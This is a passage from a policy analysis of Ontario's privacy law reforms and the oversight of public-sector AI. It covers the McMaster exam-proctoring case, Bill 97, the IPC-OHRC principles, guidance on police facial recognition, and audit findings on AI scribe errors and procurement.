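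Recommendation 21 would have placed legal duties directly on vendors. A company that received personal information from a public body would have had to use it only for the authorized purpose and report any breach to that body. Contracts can impose the same duties, but a single university may have little leverage over a large software company. McMaster's contract with Respondus required the company to report security incidents but did not adequately restrict its use of recordings.

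Recommendations 24 and 25 would have prohibited reprisals against whistleblowers and made such reprisals an offence. The bill protected only a whistleblower's identity, which an employer can often guess. The IPC also wanted clearer authority to disclose information when its work requires, special protection for children's information, and a review of FIPPA at least every five years. It opposed using FIPPA, a privacy law, to let ServiceOntario keep and use more customer information.

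Schedule 2 as enacted contains none of the changes in recommendations 15 to 27. Recommendation 28, on municipal bodies, was not acted on until 2026.

### The McMaster case under the amended Act

If McMaster adopted Monitor today, it would have to write a privacy impact assessment. It wrote one voluntarily in 2020, but it still had no specific contract for Monitor, and the vendor used students' recordings for its own purposes. A compulsory assessment must say how the university will use each type of information, and the IPC can ask to read it, so someone would be more likely to notice such problems. But the risks FIPPA requires it to assess are theft, loss, and unauthorized use or disclosure, so McMaster could complete the assessment without asking whether the software wrongly flags students with darker skin.

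McMaster might also have to report the vendor's unauthorized use of the recordings as a breach, depending on the risk of significant harm. Samples without names, held by researchers under a duty of confidentiality, might not pose enough risk. If they did, McMaster would have to notify the students, who would then have an express right to complain to the IPC.

Kosseim could now order McMaster to fix its notice, protect the recordings properly and stop letting Respondus use them to improve its products. If Respondus refused to cooperate, she could probably order the university to stop using Monitor, because no milder step would bring the university into compliance. She still could not order Respondus to do anything, or make its engineers explain the algorithm under oath.

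Most of the Commissioner's seven AI safeguards would remain recommendations. The ban on training with students' information is enforceable because it restricts how that information is used. FIPPA contains no duty to perform an algorithmic impact assessment, consult students or offer an in-person exam, so she cannot enforce those safeguards.

It is less clear how FIPPA's accuracy rule applies to AI. The rule requires a public body to take reasonable steps to ensure that the personal information it uses is accurate and up to date. A false cheating flag is arguably inaccurate personal information, which would give the IPC some power over unreliable AI, but Kosseim made no finding under this rule in the 2024 McMaster case.

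The student who complained would be slightly better off, because the new whistleblowing provision covers any person, not just employees. The student could report the university and ask the IPC to keep their identity confidential, but the provision offers no protection if the university works out who they are. The IPC could open a review based on the student's information, but would not have to.

A student the software had flagged could also ask for their own recording, request a correction, and attach a statement of disagreement if the university refused the correction. WeirFoulds notes that Bill 97 extended the basic deadline for answering requests from 30 calendar days to 45 business days, or about nine weeks. The student could not, however, insist on an exam without AI or ask the IPC to overturn a finding of cheating.

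### School boards and Bill 97

If a school board used Monitor for its online exams, the IPC would probably reach the same conclusion on necessity, because MFIPPA's rule on collection has the same wording as FIPPA's. But Schedule 2 left municipal bodies out. The IPC objected in recommendation 28 that people would have weaker protection at their school or library than at a ministry. It added that municipal bodies accounted for two-thirds of the privacy breaches and complaints reported to it in each of the previous two years, even though they reported breaches voluntarily.

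The government closed most of this gap in April 2026 through Bill 97, which copied the main privacy provisions of Schedule 2 into MFIPPA. From 1 January 2027, the school board will have to assess Monitor's privacy risks and report serious breaches, and the Commissioner will be able to issue the same kinds of orders there as at a university. BLG's *Major access to information and privacy reform comes to Ontario* (2026) describes the reforms as a response to operational pressure on institutions, including a growing volume of requests.

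AMCTO, which represents municipal clerks and other staff, complained in its *Advocacy Update* that the changes ignored staff capacity and financial constraints. This is a reasonable worry for a small township, which will have the same duty as Toronto to write assessments. The government can lighten the load for routine collection by creating exemptions through regulations.

Bill 97 brought municipal bodies up to FIPPA's standard but did not raise that standard as far as the IPC had wanted. There was little opportunity to argue for more, because the bill passed without committee hearings, by 57 votes to 33 (Burns, 2026, *Ontario FOI changes ‘one of the most serious attacks’*).

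In other respects the bill reduced oversight. Ontario's data integration units link personal information from different sources and then remove people's identities. The Commissioner used to approve the standards for this work and had to review the practices of units that combine data across sectors. Since 15 September 2026, a government official, the Chief Digital and Data Officer, has set the standards, and the Commissioner's reviews have been optional. The bill also repealed FIPPA's requirement for a public index of personal information banks, which showed how provincial bodies regularly used people's information and to whom they disclosed it.

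Under a new limit on access requests, the Government of Ontario excluded records prepared or collected under EDSTA that name the outside software a school board has acquired and authorized to access students' personal information. The exclusion's stated category is cyber security, and a list of a board's software could help an attacker. Families must still receive notice when a board shares their child's data with such software, but a journalist or researcher comparing the AI products used across Ontario's schools could not obtain those records through an access request.

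## Guidance that does not bind: the 2026 joint principles, police and health care

The IPC cannot order a public body to test an AI system for errors or to let people refuse it, but it can recommend both in guidance. On 21 January 2026, the IPC and the Ontario Human Rights Commission (OHRC) issued *Principles for the Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which sets out six principles for the public sector and builds on their joint statement of May 2023. The principles cover a system's design, testing, deployment, daily operation and retirement. Public bodies should check the system against the relevant principles at each stage, as far as their role allows. A hospital that buys software cannot retrain it, but it can ask the vendor for test results and monitor how the software performs on its own patients.

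### The six principles in practice

A *valid and reliable* system does the job it was bought for and keeps doing it in the places where people will use it. Before deploying the system, the public body needs objective evidence of this, based on independent testing standards, and it should keep testing afterwards. Results from one setting may not carry over to another. For example, a speech recognition program that works well on newsreaders in a studio may do badly in a noisy clinic where many patients speak English as a second language.

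To keep a system *safe*, the public body has to watch for harm to people's health, economic security and environment as well as to their privacy. It should reassess the system before putting it to a new use. If the system becomes unsafe, the body should turn it off, temporarily or for good, and review the harm already done. After retiring a system, the body should keep it, its data and its past outputs as the law requires, so that it can explain what it did with them.

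The *privacy protective* principle starts from existing law, under which a body needs legal authority to use personal information and should use no more than the purpose requires. The body should also consider replacing real data with de-identified or synthetic data. People should learn whether an AI system uses their information and be able to ask for a review of a low-risk automated decision. For high-risk decisions, they should be able to choose a human decision-maker instead. FIPPA does not give people this choice, as McMaster's students found with their exams.

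Under the *human rights affirming* principle, public bodies should check in advance whether treating everyone the same would put some people at a disadvantage, and correct any such effects. For example, if a benefits office requires every applicant to prove their identity by facial recognition, it will turn away more of the people whose faces the software misreads. Public bodies must also respect Charter rights, for instance by not using AI to single out people who join protests.

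To be *transparent*, a body should publish a plain-language account of the system and tell people when they are dealing with AI or reading something it produced. It should also keep technical records, including the type of model, the training data and past failures. Much of this information belongs to the vendor, so a body may never get it unless it asks for it in the contract.

The *accountable* principle has the most practical detail. Before adopting a system, a body should assess its effects on privacy and human rights and complete an algorithmic impact assessment. It should name someone responsible for overseeing the system and for pausing or retiring it if it fails. People affected by the body's decisions about the system should be able to challenge them. Staff should be able to report violations to an independent oversight body without fear of reprisal.

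The two commissions also want an independent body to have the power to enforce all six principles. A school board or hospital cannot arrange that for itself, and no Ontario regulator has that power now. This part of the document is in effect addressed to the Legislature, and it repeats much of what the IPC asked for in Bill 194.

### What legal force the principles have

The principles create no new legal duties. The IPC and the OHRC "strongly encouraged" institutions to adopt them, but wrote that the principles "will ground our assessment" of how organizations adopt AI. The practical effect of each principle depends on whether a law supports it. A university that collects more personal information than it needs breaks FIPPA. A ministry whose software discriminates may break the Ontario Human Rights Code, and the OHRC can respond with public inquiries and litigation. A university that skips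 an algorithmic impact assessment breaks neither law, although it may find it harder to convince a regulator that it acted carefully.

The public message was firmer, with Kosseim saying in the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario and Ontario Human Rights Commission's *Privacy and Human Rights Commissions release joint principles for responsible use* (2026) that the principles "establish the necessary guardrails" for public institutions. That description is generous, because the principles are voluntary and Kosseim had spent the previous two years asking for binding guardrails.

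### The letter to the Secretary of Cabinet

Shortly before publication, Kosseim and Patricia DeGuire, chief commissioner of the Ontario Human Rights Commission, wrote to Michelle DiEmanuele, the Secretary of Cabinet and head of the Ontario Public Service. Their letter, *IPC-OHRC Principles and the OPS AI Directive*, came with a point-by-point comparison of the principles and the government's Responsible Use of AI Directive.

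The commissioners diplomatically described the two documents as complementary and praised the Directive for addressing whether ministries should use AI at all, as well as how. The Directive also has a principle that AI should benefit the people of Ontario, which has no direct counterpart in the commissioners' document.

The commissioners' suggestions were mostly about detail. The Directive requires systems to be reliable, and the commissioners wanted ministries to verify this independently rather than trust the vendor. The Directive also requires ministries to tell people about their use of AI, and the commissioners wanted them to account for the models and training data as well. They also warned that without more specific instructions, officials might mistake uniform treatment for equality and discriminate by accident.

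The commissioners hoped to achieve all this "without adding burden to users", which seems optimistic because independent testing takes time and money. They did not ask the government to amend the Directive or extend it to hospitals, municipalities and local police.

Four months later, the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) supported their advice about vendors. It examined a facial recognition service the government had bought to verify identities online. The vendor had tested it in 2022 on 214 people, a group the vendor described in its own report as "too small". A 2023 test of whether the software could detect impostors covered only people aged 18 to 30 and 51 to 70. The Directive requires testing on representative data, but the ministry did not challenge these gaps. It later reported that it was launching the service in phases,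 with more diverse testing and an in-person alternative.

### Police searches of mugshot databases

The IPC's guidance for police is older and much more specific. *Facial Recognition and Mugshot Databases* (2024) covers one use of facial recognition, in which police compare a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from a security camera, with booking photos. Software turns each face into a set of measurements, called a faceprint, compares the suspect's faceprint with the others, and lists the people whose similarity scores are above a chosen threshold.

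It is unclear whether police have legal authority to do this. The federal Identification of Criminals Act lets them photograph and fingerprint people charged with serious crimes, but it does not mention facial recognition. The IPC considers a faceprint new and sensitive personal information, separate from the photo, so authority to take the photo may not be enough. When the IPC published the guidance, no court or tribunal had ruled on the question, so the IPC could not tell police whether they had the authority. It therefore advised them to document their authority before starting, and to narrow the program if they found gaps.

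The advice on retention is more concrete. Mugshot databases can include people whose charges were dropped, and every search puts them at risk of a false match. If police have arrested members of some communities more than others, those communities bear more of that risk. The IPC told police to purge the records of people who were not convicted, records for less serious (summary) offences, and youth records once the legal period for access has ended. Forces already using facial recognition were to start within a year and repeat the purge at least annually. If a suspect's picture produced no match, police were to delete it within 30 days of the investigation closing, unless the law or the administration of justice required them to keep it.

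Even with a clean database, the software makes mistakes. Research cited in the guidance found that it misidentifies women and racialized people more often and does worse with photos more than five years old. A low match threshold produces more false matches, but if the threshold is high, the software can miss the right person. The IPC recommended regular tests for bias and minimum standards for picture quality, and advised against searching with sketches or photos of lookalikes.

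Only trained operators should run searches, and they should be able to reject the software's suggestions. Police should treat a match as a lead and never as a positive identification. They should log each search, including the threshold and the operator's decision, so that someone can later find out how an innocent person came under suspicion.

The IPC also wanted forces to publish annual statistics on the size and demographic makeup of their databases, the number of searches, and the leads, charges and convictions that resulted. These figures would show whether the technology solves enough crimes to justify its risks.

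Deeth Williams Wall's *Overview of IPC's guidance on facial recognition and mugshot databases* describes the guidance as non-binding. It does not bind even the IPC's own tribunal, which decides individual cases on their facts. The Ontario Association of Chiefs of Police's *IPC issues new guidance for Ontario police on facial recognition* told the province's police chiefs about the guidance and called its recommendations practical, but this notice is not evidence that any force purged its database.

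The Law Commission of Ontario, a law reform body, wants binding rules instead. It published its final report on police and court use of AI, *AI in Criminal Justice*, on 22 October 2026. According to the Commission's *Project Overview*, the report's 29 recommendations include provincial legislation, a public registry of AI systems, standard risk assessments and a dedicated supervisory body. Until that body exists, the Commission would give more oversight work to the Inspector General of Policing, the Law Enforcement Complaints Agency and other institutions.

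CBA National's *Why Canada needs AI regulation in criminal justice* (2026) reports that the Law Commission's project heard from more than 1,400 people. The project's lead, Ryan Fritsch, acknowledged there are models for self-governance but said "we need more comprehensive, coherent policies". The recommendations are not wholly independent support for the IPC, because an IPC adviser and an OHRC lawyer wrote issue papers for the project. But the advisory committee included a Toronto police official and staff from the ministries responsible for police and prosecutions, and the Law Commission found broad agreement on the need for clear legal standards.

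### An AI scribe under the six principles

On 28 January 2026, a week after the joint principles, the IPC published guidance on AI scribes. Deeth Williams Wall's *New guidance released on use of AI scribes by health information custodians* explains that some scribes also write referral letters and messages to patients. Torkin Manes' *Responsible use of AI scribes in the health care sector* describes a companion checklist for health organizations considering developing, buying or using AI scribes.

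BLG (2026) noted that the guidance applies to hospitals, clinics and physicians because all of them fall under PHIPA. It therefore applies to family doctors in private practice, whom EDSTA does not cover. British Columbia's equivalent leaves out public hospitals.

If a family doctor uses an AI scribe, the software records everything the patient says, so privacy is an issue before the appointment begins. McCarthy Tétrault's *AI scribes and privacy risks* lists valid patient consent among the main issues. The joint principles would have the doctor tell the patient about the scribe and what it does with the recording. They do not clearly give the patient a right to refuse it, because the opt-out covers high-risk automated decisions and a scribe only drafts a note. It would still be sensible for the doctor to ask permission and take notes by hand if the patient says no.

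The vendor may want to keep the recording to improve its product. Removing the patient's name would probably not make this acceptable, just as it did not for McMaster's exam recordings, because a patient describing symptoms is at least as easy to recognize as a student sitting an exam. The doctor should therefore get a contract that forbids reuse without consent and says when the vendor must delete recordings.

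An AI scribe may misunderstand a patient with a strong accent and leave a symptom out of the note, so under the validity and human rights principles the doctor needs to know how it performs with different speakers. Transparency would mean telling patients if the scribe wrote a letter they receive. If the scribe began inventing findings, the safety principle would require the doctor to stop using it and review earlier notes.

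The doctor answers for a mistake in the note, at least at first. The joint principles call for a named person in charge, and in a small clinic that is likely to be the doctor who signs the note. A hospital should name someone who can switch off the AI scribe in every department. The vendor's responsibility depends largely on the contract. A patient who received the wrong drug would normally go to the doctor's professional college or to court, because the IPC deals with how health information is handled, not with the quality of treatment.

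Sometimes the danger comes from a tool that nobody approved. The Auditor General described a September 2024 breach at an Ontario hospital, in which an AI transcription tool used by a former staff member recorded a meeting about patients and automatically sent the notes to current and former staff. Careful assessment of the hospital's approved software would not have prevented the breach.

### How accurate the scribes were

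The best Ontario evidence comes from Supply Ontario, the provincial purchasing agency, which approved 20 scribe vendors for health-care providers to buy from. It gave every vendor the same two simulated conversations between a clinician and a patient, and medical professionals checked the resulting notes. The Auditor General reviewed their comments and found errors from all 20 vendors:

- Twelve produced notes naming a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed.
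- Nine made things up, such as a referral for therapy or a statement that there were "no masses found".
- Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one conversation, and six did so in both.

Supply Ontario approved these vendors anyway, partly because accuracy counted for so little in its scoring. The Auditor General gave the following figures:

| Criterion | Share of total score | Average for approved vendors |
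|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 30% | 136 of 159 |
| Accuracy of medical notes | 4% | 12 of 20 |
| Controls on bias | 2% | 6 of 10 |
| Threat and privacy assessments | 2% | 3 of 10 |

No criterion had a minimum score at this stage, so a vendor could have scored zero for accuracy and still won approval. Five vendors submitted no threat or privacy assessments. Supply Ontario asked vendors to describe their controls on bias but did not ask for test results.

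Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for government procurement, replied that the errors arose in the province's tests of scribes, not in appointments, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*. That is true, but the province runs such tests to decide which products doctors should use. A better defence is that two conversations are too few to show how often a scribe makes mistakes, and that the audit did not compare the notes with notes doctors wrote themselves. The software has also changed. Participants in a discussion reported by the C.D. Howe Institute (2026) pointed out that the findings cover tools in use through summer 2025.

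These limits make it hard to say how dangerous the scribes were, but they do not excuse how Supply Ontario chose them. Vendors produced their notes offline and attested that they had not edited them, so a vendor could have run a recording several times and submitted the best result. Doctors who use scribes argued in Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons* that this reliance on vendors' unverified claims was a more significant finding than the hallucinations.

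Doctors are supposed to catch the remaining errors. OntarioMD, one of the organizations that advised on the purchase, told them to review every note, but the software did not have to make them confirm that they had. England's National Health Service went further in April 2025, telling hospitals and clinicians to use only scribes registered as medical devices.

Canada's privacy regulators also want legislation, but their September 2026 resolution on AI in health is not binding. If Ontario enacted the governance requirements in the resolution, AI scribe vendors would have their own legal duties, and family doctors would no longer have to negotiate every safeguard by contract.

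### Whether guidance changes conduct

The main argument for guidance is that public bodies are buying AI systems now, and cabinet has made no AI rules under EDSTA. A school board can already use the joint principles to decide what to ask a vendor. Guidance can also influence large purchases. In reply to the Auditor General, Supply Ontario promised to review the IPC's guidelines and adopt best practices for buying AI scribes. It also agreed to set minimum scores for future AI purchases, although it refused to give security, bias and accuracy more weight. The title of Baker McKenzie's *Ontario AI scribe guidance signals emerging regulatory baseline* (2026) suggests that lawyers take the IPC's advice seriously too.

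Nobody has to follow the guidance, and the government's experience with voluntary measures among its own staff is discouraging. By August 2025, only 1,800 of 55,000 public servants had taken an optional course on responsible AI use. Microsoft Copilot Chat, the only generative AI site the government had approved, accounted for 6 percent of staff use of such sites that spring and summer. Institutions may well comply more readily, since a hospital that has heard from its regulator faces more pressure than an employee choosing a chatbot. Still, a hospital with a tight budget will be tempted to skip the expensive parts, such as independent testing.

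Guidance should work best where the IPC also has binding powers. The IPC can fine a clinic that misuses patients' recordings, so clinics have a strong reason to follow its advice on vendors reusing them. Its advice on accuracy and bias has less force because privacy law only partly covers those problems.

Making the guidance mandatory would help, but someone would also have to check compliance. The Directive was already mandatory for the ministry that bought the facial recognition service, and the ministry still accepted the vendor's inadequate tests. The Auditor General's recommendations, like the guidance, are not binding, but the ministry reported that after the audit it blocked high-risk AI websites and raised Copilot Chat's use to about 23,000 people a month. The Auditor General has not verified those claims and plans to check them in a two-year follow-up.
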